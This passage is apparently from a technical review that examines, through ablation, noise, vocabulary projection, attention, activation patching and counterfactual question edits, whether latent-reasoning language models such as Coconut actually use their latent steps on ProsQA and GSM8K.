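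Cui and colleagues report two different scores for Coconut on GPT-2 under noise. Accuracy falls from 97.8% to 89.0% in the main results but stays at 97.8% in an appendix table. They don't explain the difference of 44 questions out of 500, which chance would almost never produce if every question received its own random noise. They may have used a different saved version of the model, since sensitivity to noise can vary during training, or placed the noise differently, or made a copying error. Both scores are far above guessing, but the claim that noise has no effect at all is secure only for the Llama model.

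The CoT results have a different problem. With noise in the last token before the answer, CoT accuracy fell from 90.6% to 0.4% on Llama and from 81.0% to zero on GPT-2. Cui and colleagues contrast this with the latent methods and conclude that those methods take shortcuts. But ProsQA offers two options, so a model that has lost all its information and still names one of them should be right about half the time. To score near zero, it would have to either pick the wrong option almost every time, which would require knowing the right one, or fail to produce a valid answer. It is much more likely that the noise stopped the CoT model from producing a valid answer and, if so, its score is little evidence of how much it relied on its reasoning.

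The same doubt applies to a modified version of Coconut that Cui and colleagues trained to depend on its latent steps. Its score fell from 93.6% to 4.4% under noise, which they took as a sign that the modification had worked. It may have, but a score so far below 50% can't come from lost information alone. CoLaR's scores under noise, 46.8% on GPT-2 and 60.9% on Llama, are closer to what we would expect from a model that can still answer but guesses between the options.

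### The same tests on arithmetic

All of these interventions sharply reduce accuracy on GSM8K. A typical question asks how much a man spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. The solver has to calculate the number of yogurts (60), then the number of packs of four (15), and then the total cost ($75). The next table gives the accuracy of Coconut on GPT-2, in percent, before and after each intervention.

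| Intervention | ProsQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the latent steps (Aswal and colleagues) | 98.0 → 97.8 | 35.7 → 7.7 |
| Replace them with the average (Dilgren and Wiegreffe) | 98.0 → 98.0 | 33.1 → 7.1 |
| Add noise (Cui and colleagues) | 97.8 → 89.0 or 97.8 | 34.1 → 3.8 |

Coconut can therefore learn to use latent steps, and these tests can detect when it does, so the ProsQA results are hard to dismiss as a failure of the method. The early-stopping results are consistent with this. On GSM8K, Coconut on GPT-2 needed an average of 69% of its latent steps before its answer settled.

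The size of the drop is a less reliable guide. Without its latent steps, Coconut scored 7.7% on GSM8K, less than half the 16.5% scored by Hao and colleagues' no-CoT model. Losing the steps should not make a model worse than one that never had any, so part of the drop probably comes from running the model in conditions it wasn't trained for. Dependence also varies between models. Replacing the latent steps with their average lowered Coconut's accuracy by 26.0 points on GPT-2 but only 5.8 on Llama. When noise replaced the steps, the Llama model still solved 20.6% of the problems, down from 37.0%.

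Hao and colleagues suggest that GSM8K demands more computational capacity. That fits the controls, where feeding hidden states back scored 10 points higher than pause tokens on GSM8K but almost no higher on ProsQA. GPT-2 may have enough capacity to search a ProsQA graph in one pass but not to interpret a story and carry out several calculations.

### Unnecessary steps can still have an effect

A model that scores just as well without its latent steps may still use them when they are present. If another circuit compensates for their removal, the unchanged score shows only that the model can solve the task without them.

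Aswal and colleagues identified the directions in each latent step along which a small change would most affect the model's error. Removing each step's component along those directions left accuracy on ProsQA intact. Multiplying that component by factors of up to 100 changed answers significantly more often than doing the same to random directions. This was true of both Coconut and the pause-token control. Aswal and colleagues conclude that the use of latent steps is a matter of degree and that calling the steps "bypassed" is too simple.

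Magnifying a latent step a hundredfold can change the model's answer on ProsQA, so the latent steps remain connected to the answer. But the model would never produce a step like that, so the experiment is better evidence that latent steps can change an answer than that they normally do. When Aswal and colleagues used activation patching on ordinary latent steps, the steps had almost no effect on ProsQA answers.

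Deletion can also change how a model reasons. Deleting the latent steps of one of their Coconut variants raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 30.8% to 39.1%, close to the 41.9% of their CoT model. The variant probably went back to writing out its reasoning, since its training had continued to include examples from other stages, some with written steps. Cui and colleagues saw a similar variant write the missing steps in words when it had fewer latent ones. The same explanation fits the result on ProsQA, where written chains do worse and deletion lowered the variant's accuracy from 96.0% to 91.8%.

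If the variant switches to written reasoning, these scores do not measure how well it answers without intermediate steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe prevented this switch by making the model answer immediately, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prevented it by comparing the probabilities of the two options.

### Bypassing the steps without using a cue

The ablation results establish that step bypass occurs on ProsQA, but not that the model uses a surface cue. On the Eva question, a model without its latent steps would do equally well whether it followed the links to gerpus within its layers or counted incoming links.

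The original controls provide some evidence that the models follow links internally rather than rely on a simple cue. The no-CoT model trained on the same questions and answers, so it had access to every cue in the questions, but it reached only 76.7%. Other models, trained with written chains that were gradually removed, scored above 95%. If those scores came from a simple cue, such as the number of incoming links, the models probably wouldn't have needed written chains to learn it. It seems more likely that the chains taught them to follow links, and that they learned to do so internally as the written steps disappeared.

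This is not conclusive, because some cues may be hard to learn from answers alone. Written chains show a model which statements connect, so they might also help it learn the shortcut of choosing the option closer to the individual, regardless of link direction.

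## Reading attention and hidden states

Fine-tuned Coconut models answer ProsQA questions almost as well without their latent steps, but they might still use those steps to search when they have them. Several groups have therefore tried to find out what the steps contain, mostly with two methods that are easy to apply but whose results are easy to over-interpret.

### What the two methods measure

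A language model normally applies its output layer, softmax(*Wh*), only to the top layer's vector at the last position. *Vocabulary projection*, also called the logit lens, applies it to any hidden state. If "lempus" gets a high probability, the output layer would turn that vector into "lempus". GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn words into vectors and vectors back into words, so Rizvi-Martel and colleagues treat the projection as a measure of how similar a latent step is to each word. But softmax produces probabilities that add up to 1 even for a meaningless vector. The projection also misses any information that the output layer ignores.

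Attention scores describe how information moves between positions. At each position, an attention head gives a weight α*ⱼ* to every position *j* up to that point. The weights add up to 1, and the head's output is the weighted sum

Σ α*ⱼv*ⱼ,

where *v*ⱼ is a vector computed from the hidden state at position *j*. A high weight means that the head takes much of its output from that position. It does not show what information the position holds or whether later layers use it. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, so any simple picture of its attention has to average over them or leave most of them out.

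### Coconut's next words as a search tree

Hao and colleagues based their breadth-first account on the words Coconut produces when its latent reasoning stops early. They made the model switch to written reasoning after one or two latent steps and recorded the probability of each category it might name first. The tokenizer splits category names into pieces, so they multiplied the probabilities of the pieces to get the probability of each name.

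In their example, Alex belongs directly to four categories: lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. After one latent step, lempus had the highest probability, at 0.33. After two, the highest was 0.87 for rorpus, which comes under grimpus rather than lempus. When the model began writing out the rest of its chain after one latent step, it ended at an irrelevant category, but when it began after two, it reached the right answer.

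This looks like breadth-first search. After the first step, lempus is the most probable category but does not have most of the probability, as if the model were keeping several branches open. After the second step, the candidates are one level deeper, and the most probable one is not a child of lempus, so the model does not seem to have committed to that branch.

Hao and colleagues found a similar trend across the test set: probability was more spread out after the first latent step than after the second. The model also separated right from wrong categories more clearly when they were close to the end of a branch. Hao and colleagues interpret the probabilities as estimates of how likely each category is to lead to the answer, and argue that delaying a choice helps because categories near the end are easier to judge.

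However, a probability of 0.33 can mean that the model is uncertain. A CoT model also assigns a probability to every possible first word, but this doesn't show that it is exploring all of them. The two readings in the Alex example come from separate continuations, so they don't show that the model reached rorpus by extending a branch through grimpus that it had stored in the first latent step. It could have worked out the whole path from the question and named a different part of it each time. Categories near the end of a branch are also easier for almost any solver to judge, because fewer links are left to check.

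The move to deeper candidates may also come directly from the training schedule. In stage 1, the first link the model has to write for Tom starts at terpus, and in stage 2 it starts at brimpus. Training therefore teaches the model to name a category one link away after one latent step and two links away after two, whether or not the latent steps search.

### The answer at the first latent step

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues projected the latent steps directly instead of making the model continue in words. At each step, they divided the probability among four groups: the correct next category, its wrong neighbours, the final answer and everything else in the graph. For Tom, the groups at the first step would be terpus, dumpus, lempus and the remaining names.

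In a CoT model, the correct next category had most of the probability at first, and the final answer became the most probable only at the end, as we would expect from a model that follows the chain. In Coconut fine-tuned from GPT-2, the final answer was the most probable from the first reading onward, with no progression through the intermediate categories. The comparison covers 300 questions for Coconut but only 50 for CoT, which took more resources to test. The patterns are so different that the smaller sample is not a serious problem.

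By contrast, on the 17 questions that Coconut answered correctly only with its latent steps, the final answer had only about 25% to 35% of the probability and unrelated categories had about 70%. The first pass may therefore not have settled these questions.

These percentages are shares of the probability given to names in the graph, not of the total probability. Aswal and colleagues found that, for Coconut on GPT-2, the most probable token overall at every latent position was the marker that introduces the answer. The names might therefore have had only a small share of the total. Both results suggest that the model is ready to answer, but the right name's dominance may be less impressive than the normalised shares make it look.

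Someone who reads only the latent steps this way can also underestimate how settled the answer is. On PrOntoQA, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that Coconut assigned about 93% of the probability to the correct label, true or false, before latent reasoning began. That share fell to about 60% during the latent steps and recovered afterwards.

The method can detect intermediate steps when a model has them. In two-layer Coconut models trained from scratch on a simplified ProsQA, the correct next category ranked first at each intermediate step, though its wrong neighbours still had a substantial share. In 8- and 12-layer models trained the same way, the final answer appeared early, as it did in fine-tuned GPT-2. Depth may partly explain the early answer, since a deeper network can follow more links before its first latent step.

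### The same pattern without feedback

If the search pattern comes from feeding hidden states back into the model, the pause-token control should not show it. Aswal and colleagues tested this by applying Hao and colleagues' method to many questions. After *k* latent steps, or *k* pause tokens, they started the continuation with "Every" and measured the probability of each category *k* links from the individual. They used only questions with at least two such categories, which left 461 questions at the first step and 182 at the fourth, but only 26 at the fifth, too few to support a conclusion.

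They also tested their mixed-stage variant of Coconut, which spent about 30% of its training updates on stages other than the current one. The variant kept the feedback loop, so a change in its pattern would suggest that the training schedule was the cause.

The table gives the GPT-2 results. "Top" is the percentage of questions on which the most probable candidate leads to the answer. "Spread" is the entropy of the probabilities divided by its maximum, so 0 means one candidate has all the probability and 1 means all candidates are equally probable.

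| Steps | Coconut: top | Control: top | Mixed stages: top | Coconut: spread | Control: spread | Mixed stages: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 90.7 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 63.2 | 71.6 | 89.1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 85.2 | 88.6 | 86.6 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 92.9 | 97.3 | 70.9 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

Coconut's probability starts spread across categories and ends concentrated on one that leads to the answer, as Hao and colleagues described. The control shows the same pattern without feedback, and by the fourth step it picks a correct category slightly more often than Coconut does. The mixed-stage variant uses feedback, but its choices start accurate and get worse with depth. The pattern is therefore not evidence that feedback performs a search.

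The main result also holds on Llama-3.2-1B, where the control again matches Coconut. The reversal in the mixed-stage variant seems specific to GPT-2. On Llama, that variant is most confident at an intermediate step.

The total probability of the candidates, the categories directly above the individual, raises a further problem for the idea that the model holds several branches open. After one latent step on GPT-2, that total rounds to 0.00 in both Coconut and the control. In Hao and colleagues' example, lempus alone received 0.33. The mixed-stage variant gave the candidates 0.97 in total, but 0.85 went to those that lead to the answer, which leaves little for the wrong branches. Holding several branches open would require some probability on those too.

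The training schedule may explain the near-zero total. For every question, the last written link that training removes is the one ending at the answer. A model that has finished training may therefore continue "Every" with the category just before the answer, however many latent steps it has taken. The measured candidates would then gain probability at later steps because the measurement had reached that category's depth, not because the model had searched further. This explanation is untested, but it would apply equally to Coconut and the control.

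Ranking the candidates correctly may not take much reasoning either. GPT-2 with no training on ProsQA answers only 2.4% of the questions, yet when it continued "Every" with no latent steps, its highest-ranked candidate led to the answer 81.3% of the time. It gave the candidates little probability overall, so the 81.3% describes only their order. This order probably comes from language models' tendency to repeat words that followed the same word earlier. In the Tom question, "terpus" follows "Every" four times and "dumpus" never does. Categories that lead to the answer tend to have more outgoing links, so repetition alone would favour them.

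### Deeper categories at later steps

In *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (November 2026) measured the link between depth and latent steps more directly by recording the probability of every category after each latent step. Across ProsQA, categories further from the individual tended to gain support later, with a Spearman correlation of 0.833 (1 means two rankings agree perfectly).

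They used the small symbolic model that Zhu and colleagues developed for their work on reachability, not a fine-tuned GPT-2. According to Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, models of this kind are trained to predict the *i*th node of the chain after *i* latent steps. These targets link depth to step number, so a high correlation mainly shows that the model learned its training targets.

Chen and colleagues report no pause-token control, and such a control might not reproduce the correlation. With only two layers and no feedback, it might be unable to follow a four-link chain. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' two-layer models need their latent steps, since their accuracy falls from 94.5% to 13.8% without them. A 12-layer control could more plausibly trace the whole chain in one pass and still learn to identify the *i*th node at the *i*th pause token. It would then show a similar correlation without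 searching step by step.

An intervention by Chen and colleagues is better evidence that this model's latent steps contribute to its answers. They replaced one early latent step with the vector for its most probable word, which considerably delayed the rise of the right answer. A random change of the same size had much less effect, so the delay was not just a result of disturbing the model. The latent step seems to have contained something useful besides its top word, as we would expect if it held several candidates.

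The later steps look less like BFS, which can stop once it reaches one of the options. The model kept changing its top candidate after the correct answer had ranked first. Chen and colleagues report that later steps corrected the answer at a rate of 16.1% and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one at a rate of 15.6%, so the changes produced almost no net gain.

### Intermediate results in arithmetic

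The same questions arise for GSM8K, where latent steps do affect accuracy. Shen and colleagues projected CODI's latent steps into words and found intermediate results of the calculation, which they took as a sign that the model was using those steps as a scratchpad. In the yogurt problem, an intermediate result would be 60 or 15, appearing before the final 75.

Aswal and colleagues checked how often the decoded tokens matched a result from the written solution. On GPT-2, the match rate over all positions was 41.5% for CODI and 45.4% for Coconut, but 62.1% for the pause-token control. CODI's match rate alternated between high and low, at 75.1%, 0.5% and 73.0% in the first three positions. The rate also alternated, at 51.6%, 7.1% and 40.6%, when the researchers gave latent steps to an ordinary CoT model that had never trained with them. CODI's alternation largely disappeared on Llama.

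Readability is a poor guide to how much a model depends on its latent steps. The control had the most readable positions on GPT-2, but removing them lowered its accuracy by only 5 points, compared with 28 for Coconut.

Cui and colleagues looked for BFS on GSM8K by letting a model take one to five latent steps and then sampling 100 written completions. For comparison, they started another set of runs with the same number of written steps. They used their Coconut variant that still writes out the remaining steps, because the standard model often skipped them.

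After one latent step, the 100 runs produced an average of 18.8 different next steps, compared with 3.7 after one written step. This suggests that a latent step leaves more possibilities open. But the average rose only to 20.4 after two latent steps and then fell to 15.8 after five. Cui and colleagues argue that a true BFS would keep accumulating candidates, so they conclude that the model drops some possibilities.

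That conclusion is reasonable, but the shrinking number of candidates does not rule out BFS. A search frontier can also shrink when branches end, and a word problem has no fixed graph that would show how many candidates there should be. The stronger evidence is that the additional variety did not make the most common answer more accurate. After one step, at least one of the 100 runs was right on 82.3% of problems with latent reasoning and 62.2% with written reasoning, but the most common answer was right about 44% of the time in both cases. After five latent steps, the most common answer was right about 4 percentage points less often than with written steps. Some of the variety may only reflect uncertainty.

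### Where the answer's attention goes

Cui and colleagues also examined attention while Coconut produced its answer. Their ProsQA example is the Eva question, whose answer, gerpus, is three tokens long. For each token, they listed the ten positions with the highest attention scores, after excluding the top one, which was consistently an *attention sink*, a position that attracts a lot of attention whatever the content. For all three tokens, these ten positions were in the question, and none was a latent step.

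In their GSM8K example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She uses seven and sells the rest for $2 each, and the model must work out her daily earnings. When the model produced the answer, 18, most of the top ten positions were latent steps. Cui and colleagues take the contrast as further evidence that Coconut relies on latent reasoning for arithmetic but not for ProsQA.

Each of these is a single example, and the ProsQA one is weaker than it looks. The Eva question has roughly 150 tokens, compared with six latent steps, so ten positions picked at random would miss all six about two times in three. The GSM8K example is harder to explain by chance, because its question is much shorter and the latent steps still dominate.

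Aswal and colleagues averaged attention over whole test sets. They took the marker just before the answer, at position *t*, and averaged its attention to each earlier position *j* over all *L* layers and *H* heads:

ᾱ*ⱼ* = (1/*LH*) Σ α*ₗₕ*(*t*, *j*)

They then summed the averages for the question and for the latent steps. On ProsQA, Coconut and CODI gave little attention to their latent steps, which matches Cui and colleagues' example. But the pause-token control on GPT-2 attended to its pause tokens, although its score barely changes without them. Even the untrained GPT-2 gave considerable attention to latent positions that the researchers had inserted. The opposite mismatch occurs on GSM8K, where Coconut on Llama gave little attention to its latent steps, but removing them lowered its accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1%.

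### Whether attention explains a prediction

The debate over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions is older than latent reasoning. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks with an attention layer, on tasks such as classifying film reviews. They found that attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changed when they removed the word. For many examples, they could also find very different attention weights that led to nearly the same prediction. They argued that the original weights therefore do not explain why the model made its prediction.

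Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for one example at a time without changing the rest of the model, so a trained model would not have produced the alternative weights. They instead trained entire models to make the same predictions with different attention, which was harder on some datasets than on others. They also showed that the original weights carried useful information, since they could help a simpler network make predictions. In their view, a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, and whether attention provides one depends on the task and the purpose of the explanation.

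The latent reasoning results fit both positions. The pause-token control supports Jain and Wallace's warning, because it attends to positions it doesn't need. But attention is informative for Coconut on ProsQA, where the model attends little to its latent steps and deleting them has little effect. Attention can suggest which positions matter, and an intervention can then test whether they do.

After several transformer layers, the hidden state at a word's position also contains information from other parts of the question. When the answer attends to "gerpus" in the question, it may be retrieving the result of a search that earlier layers carried out at that position. Attention to the question therefore does not imply that the model relied on a surface cue.

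### Copying hidden states between questions

Aswal and colleagues used activation patching to test which positions carry the answer. To see how it works, suppose the original question is the one about Eva, with the answer gerpus, and its partner is the one about Tom, with the answer lempus. The test takes three runs:

1. The clean run answers the Eva question, and the researchers save its hidden states.
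2. The corrupted run answers the Tom question instead.
3. The patched run also answers the Tom question, but with some hidden states copied in from the clean run.

If the copied states carry the answer, the third run should move towards gerpus. Aswal and colleagues measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. They compare the output of each altered run with that of the clean run, average over the tokens of the answer, and calculate

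*IE* = 1 − KL(patched) / KL(corrupted).

A value of 1 means the patch fully restores the clean output, 0 means it has no effect, and a negative value means it moves the output further from the clean output.

For Coconut on GPT-2 and ProsQA, the average divergence of the corrupted run was 15.3. Copying in all the question positions reduced it to 1.6, so *IE* is about 0.90. Copying in only the best question position gave an *IE* of about 0.65. Copying in the latent steps, even all of them together, restored nothing. CODI and the pause-token control showed the same contrast.

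On GSM8K, copying the question positions restored only about half of Coconut's clean output. For both Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, copying the latent steps together restored more than copying any other group of positions. The rest of the input still came from a different problem, so latent steps can carry an answer strongly enough to override the question. On Llama, this remained true for CODI, but Coconut's latent steps had a negligible effect.

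The success of the question positions on ProsQA is unsurprising, because those positions contain the graph. The failure of the latent steps is more informative, but a latent step might encode "the second option" rather than "gerpus". If so, it would refer to scrompus when copied into the Tom question, and the measure would record no recovery even though the step had encoded the answer's position. This probably matters little, because in the deletion experiments Coconut still finds the right option without any latent steps.

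Copying only the output of the attention layers, rather than the complete hidden state, showed that the latent steps have a small effect on ProsQA. On Llama, copying complete latent states into Coconut sometimes made the output worse. The steps therefore have some effect, but these experiments give no evidence that they carry the answer. The model seems to get the answer from the question positions, either by searching or by using a surface cue.

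## Editing the question to see whether the answer follows

Unlike ablation, editing the question can distinguish a model that follows links within its layers from one that compares link counts. A model that follows links should change its answer when an edit makes the other option correct, and keep it when an edit changes only a surface cue.

### Contrast sets

Edits that change the right answer go back to *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), which recommended that benchmark builders also make small changes to their test questions, usually ones that alter the right answer. For example, rewriting a few phrases can turn a negative film review into a positive one. The edits should preserve any accidental patterns in the original, so that a model relying on them will repeat its old answer.

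A contrast set *C*(*x*) is a group of such variations on a question *x*. A model is consistent on the set if it gets every member right:

*ŷ*(*x*′) = *y*′ for all (*x*′, *y*′) in *C*(*x*).

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten benchmarks, and the models they tested did worse on the edited questions in all ten. On DROP, which asks for calculations based on a paragraph of text, the model's F1 score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and it was consistent on only 39.0% of the sets. The edited questions were not much harder for people. On film reviews, researchers who had not written the edits scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions.

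A failure on a contrast set is more informative than a success, because it shows that the model's rule is wrong near that question, whereas a model that passes may still fail on edits that nobody wrote. Gardner and colleagues also advised against automating edits that change the answer, because a program usually can't make them unless it can already solve the task. ProsQA is an exception, since breadth-first search solves it exactly.

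### Redirecting one link

Jin and colleagues used this property to edit the ProsQA test questions automatically. Their program works as follows:

1. It takes the last link of the intended chain and redirects it to the other option.
2. It runs a breadth-first search from the individual, and accepts the edit if the old answer has become unreachable and the other option reachable.
3. If that fails, it looks for another link that every route to the old answer passes through, redirects that link to the other option, and searches again.

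In the Tom question, the first attempted edit succeeds. Changing "Every brimpus is a lempus" to "Every brimpus is a scrompus" makes scrompus the right answer. The other 22 statements and the final question stay the same.

Of the 500 test questions, 335 qualified at the first attempt and 70 at the second. The other 95 have an alternative path around every link, so no single change can reverse the answer. Questions with short chains qualified less often. About two thirds of the three-step questions did, compared with all twelve of the six-step ones. The 405 accepted questions therefore have slightly longer chains on average than the full test set. The selection did not use the models' answers.

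### Counterfactual responsiveness

Let *A* be the right answer to the original question *x*, and *B* the right answer to the edited question *x*′. Jin and colleagues define contrast consistency (CC) as the share of pairs on which a model gets both versions right:

CC = *P*(*ŷ*(*x*) = *A* and *ŷ*(*x*′) = *B*).

*Counterfactual responsiveness* (CFR) considers only the pairs on which the model got the original right:

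CFR = *P*(*ŷ*(*x*′) = *B* | *ŷ*(*x*) = *A*) = CC / accuracy on the originals.

CC penalises a model for failing the original question, whereas CFR measures how often a right answer changes when it should. The results for each GPT-2 model come from the saved version with the best validation accuracy. CFR was 0.725 for CoT, 0.166 for Coconut, 0.038 for CODI and 0.003 for the no-CoT model.

Guessing at random between the two options would give a CFR of 0.5, so the last three models were mostly repeating their old answers rather than guessing. Coconut got 391 of the 405 originals right. When those questions were edited, it switched to the new answer on 65 and repeated the old one on the other 326. The no-CoT model switched to the new answer on one of the roughly 325 questions it had originally answered correctly. Random guessing would give a CC of 0.25, but Coconut scored 0.16 despite getting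 96.5% of the originals right.

The CoT model was less accurate on the originals, at 75.6%, but its answers followed most of the edits, with a CFR close to 0.7 for chains of every length. We would expect this if its written chain determines its answer. Once it has written that Tom's chain leads to brimpus, it only has to find the statement that begins "Every brimpus" and copy the ending.

### What else the edit changes

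A contrast set should leave surface cues unchanged, but these edits change the link counts. Every edit gives the new answer one more incoming link, and the 335 edits to a last link also remove one from the old answer. In the Tom question, lempus and scrompus start with one incoming link each, and after the edit lempus has none and scrompus has two.

The right option in ProsQA tends to have fewer incoming links, so the edit makes the old answer look even more like a right answer. A model that picked the option with fewer incoming links would therefore have a CFR close to zero. The next table shows how four possible rules would handle the Tom question. The last column adds a second change, from "Every rorpus is a scrompus" to "Every rorpus is a lempus", which restores both options to one incoming link.

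| Rule | Original: lempus is right | One link redirected: scrompus is right | Two endings swapped: scrompus is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the links from Tom | lempus | scrompus | scrompus |
| Pick the option with fewer incoming links | tie | lempus | tie |
| Reject the option that traces back to other people | lempus | lempus | scrompus |
| Pick the option that appears in a statement | tie | scrompus | tie |

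The no-CoT model's results fit the second rule well. Its CFR is almost zero, and its 80.2% accuracy on the original questions is close to the 78% estimated earlier for this rule when every right option has one incoming link. Most of the 405 questions are probably close to that case, because a last link qualifies only if no other route from the individual reaches the old answer. The estimate is rough, so the match may be partly luck.

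Coconut cannot be relying on this rule alone, since its accuracy on the original questions is far above 78%. It may combine the rule with some search, in which case the edit makes the two give different answers.

A model could also be using the third rule, which rejects the option connected to other people. In the original question, scrompus traces back to Davis and Alex, and lempus only to Tom. After the edit, scrompus traces back to all three people and lempus to nobody, so the model would still choose lempus. Applying this rule requires following several links, so the model would be doing multi-step inference despite a very low CFR. There is no direct evidence that Coconut works this way, but the possibility means that a low CFR does not prove reliance on a surface cue.

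The fourth rule shows that a high CFR is also inconclusive. After the edit, no statement mentions lempus, so a model could get the new answer right just by choosing the option that appears in the statements. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a shortcut could produce a high CFR.

Swapping two endings would be a cleaner test, because it changes the answer but leaves every link count unchanged. Cheng and Zhang made such swaps for their own small models. If a fine-tuned Coconut model followed swaps much more often than single-link edits, the link counts would account for much of its low CFR. The 70 edits that redirect an earlier link could partly check this, because they leave the old answer with all its incoming links. But Jin and colleagues break CFR down by chain length, not by which link they redirected.

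### Whether the edited graphs are too unfamiliar

A model might also fail because the edited questions are unlike anything in its training data. Jin and colleagues reply that ProsQA's own program could generate every edited graph if it added the nodes in a different order. Even if that is true, the program could not generate every edited question. It gives people's names to nodes without parents, so it never offers a category with no incoming links as an option. The edited Tom question includes such an option, and the editing procedure explicitly allows this.

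As a control, they also changed one statement in 345 of the 405 questions without changing the right answer. Late in training, Coconut got 96.81% of these questions right, compared with 20.87% when the edit to the same questions changed the answer. Changing a statement therefore does not generally disrupt the model. But as they point out, a model could pass this control by ignoring the edit. The old answer also has to remain reachable in the control, so the control cannot reproduce the odd situation in the Tom question, where the old answer loses its only link.

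The CoT model's results are stronger evidence that the edited questions are manageable, since it is also a fine-tuned GPT-2 and its answers changed to match most of the same edits. Coconut's answers did too earlier in its training, when it still wrote out part of the chain. But both models could look up one statement at a time. Unfamiliar graphs may be harder for a model that answers without writing anything.

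Unfamiliarity may therefore explain some of Coconut's failures, but those failures would still count against the claim that Coconut has learned a general search. The edited graphs are no larger than the originals, and a solver that follows links from Tom does not use the number of links that enter lempus. If an option without incoming links is enough to make Coconut answer wrongly, its method depends on more than which nodes Tom can reach.

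### Moving latent steps between the two versions

Edited pairs also improve the patching test. An original question and its edited version have the same names and the same options in the same order, so a latent step that encodes "the second option" refers to the same word in both.

Jin and colleagues swapped Coconut's latent steps between the original and edited versions of each question, at three points in training. Swapping all the latent steps changed 2 of 2,430 answers, and swapping only the first two also changed 2. These totals overstate the evidence somewhat, because when the model gives both versions the same answer, a swap should change nothing even if the latent steps determine that answer. By the answer counts they report, the model named one option for the original and the other for the edited version in about 870 cases. Two changes out of about 870 is still almost none, so the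 latent steps seem to have carried very little information about which option was right.

Cheng and Zhang got a very different result with their bottleneck model, which must answer from its latent steps alone. They used pairs of questions with two swapped endings and chains of eight links, longer than any in training. Copying a single latent step raised by up to 69.9 percentage points the share of answers matching the other version. Latent steps can therefore carry the result of a search when the model has no other source for its answer.

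Seeing the original problem can also make a model rely less on written intermediate steps. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) has Qwen3.5-27B summarise a problem as a graph of causal relations and then answer from the summary. Given a valid replacement graph that implied the opposite answer, the model followed it in 173 of 192 cases, while writing the same graph differently changed only 2 answers. When the model could also see the original problem, it followed the replacement only 28.1% of the time. Standard Coconut can always see the question, so it could also disregard its intermediate steps.

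### Changing the cue and keeping the chain

Unlike the tests so far, which change the right answer, Cheng and Zhang's matched pairs change only the link counts, so they test more directly whether a model uses those counts.

For the first set of pairs, they redirected one or two links outside the intended chain to the right option in one version and to the wrong option in the other. In the Tom question, "Every yimpus is a boompus" could become "Every yimpus is a lempus" in the first version and "Every yimpus is a scrompus" in the second. Tom cannot reach yimpus, so lempus remains the right answer in both. But lempus has more incoming links in the first version, and scrompus has more in the second. A model that follows links from Tom should do equally well on both.

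The number of incoming links strongly affected only the no-CoT and pause-token models. They did much worse when the right option had more incoming links, on both short and long chains.

The second set tests the link counts at the first step. The individual in each question links to two categories, only one of which leads to the answer. Cheng and Zhang took links that were not part of the intended chain and moved them from one of these categories to the other. For example, "Every terpus is a fompus" might become "Every dumpus is a fompus", which gives the wrong category more outgoing links without changing the answer.

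This edit strongly affected the CoT model, which tended to start with the category that had fewer incoming links relative to its outgoing links. When that category was the wrong one, the model's first written step and final answer became less accurate. The edit barely affected the other four models.

These results are good evidence that some models use link counts, because nothing else relevant differs within a pair. Together with the no-CoT model's near-zero CFR, they are strong evidence that models trained only on questions and answers rely on the options' incoming links. The two studies used different models and edits, and this shortcut would produce both results.

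The evidence is much weaker for Coconut. Cheng and Zhang trained their small latent models from scratch on 400,000 questions and never showed them a written chain, so these models' resistance to the cue doesn't show that a fine-tuned Coconut model resists it too. The pause-token result doesn't apply to Coconut's pause-token control either. Running the same matched pairs on a fine-tuned Coconut model and its control would test this directly.

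### Planting a cue in the training data

A different approach is to add a known cue to the training data and see whether the model learns it. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* did this with Coconut versions of Llama 3 8B on two benchmarks other than ProsQA.

On HotpotQA, the researchers had GPT-4o write a passage of background about the right answer and put it before each training question. The passage was not supposed to state the answer, but it could still give it away. In their illustration, a sentence about Trump visiting China comes before a question asking who the US president is. They then tested the trained model in three conditions:

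| Passage before the test question | Accuracy after training with passages | Accuracy after training without them |
|---|---|---|
| About the right answer | Near 100% | Slightly above 60% |
| None | 13% | Slightly above 60% |
| About a wrong answer | Near 0% | Slightly above 60% |

The model trained with passages had learned to name whatever the passage was about. It relied on this so heavily that it could answer few questions without a passage. When the passage favoured a wrong answer, the model almost always gave that answer.

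On MMLU, the researchers used a weaker cue: option C was right in about 75% of the training questions, but all four options were equally likely to be right in the test. The model trained on these questions chose C in about 70% of its wrong answers, compared with about 30% for a model trained on balanced data. Its overall accuracy fell only slightly, so it seems to have chosen C mainly when it did not know the answer. Any learner that had picked up how often each option was right would behave similarly.

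*Do Latent Tokens Think?* concludes that Coconut encourages reliance on shortcuts, but its experiments do not compare Coconut with a model trained on written reasoning. The HotpotQA passages always favoured the right answer in training, so no model needed the harder reasoning to answer correctly. We expect an ordinary CoT or no-CoT model to learn the same cue.

The closest thing to a CoT baseline is Coconut after its first epoch, when it still writes out all its reasoning. At that point, a passage about a wrong answer led the model to give that answer about 20% of the time. From the second epoch onward, the figure was close to 100%. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* attributes the jump to the introduction of latent steps. But by the end of the second epoch, the model had also seen the cue twice as often, and only the first written step had been replaced. A CoT model trained for two epochs on the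 same data would show which explanation is right.

Other studies give good reason to expect that such a model would learn the cue as well:

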